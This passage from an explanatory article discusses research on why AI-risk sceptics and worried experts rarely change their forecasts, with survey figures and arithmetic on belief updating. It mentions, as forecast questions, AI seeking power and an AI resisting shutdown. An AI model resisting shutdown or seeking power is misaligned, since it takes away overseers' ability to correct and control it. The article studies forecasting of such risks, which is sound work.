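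Several popular topics were less informative. Whether AI would speed up American economic growth before 2030 had no value for the median member of either group. The sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared most about progress in making AI safe. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether respected people on its own side would change their minds. That may be sensible to watch, but we still wouldn't know what would persuade those people.

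The 5% figure is for one question. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, so several answers combined might settle much more. They also may not have found the best questions. But arithmetic explains some of the resistance. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1% or above, because the average of their possible future opinions has to equal their present one. The two sides may also interpret the same question differently. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried participant might imagine one defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory test that met the definition on a technicality.

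Such small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said the work had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

Later results from the Forecasting Research Institute have clarified parts of the argument without settling it. In 2025 the institute reported that both experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, where it had found the sceptics, had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. This supports the worried group's view of the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence for their view of the danger, because in 2023 both groups already thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically important thinking by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics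 and 88% among the worried group), but disagreed about what would follow.

The 2026 survey asked a larger panel about a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These experts' forecasts therefore depend heavily on the pace of AI over the next few years, but rapid progress would not necessarily bring opposing camps closer. If it multiplied everyone's estimate by five, a sceptic would go from 0.1% to 0.5% and a worried expert from 10% to 50%, widening the gap between them from 9.9 to 49.5 percentage points.
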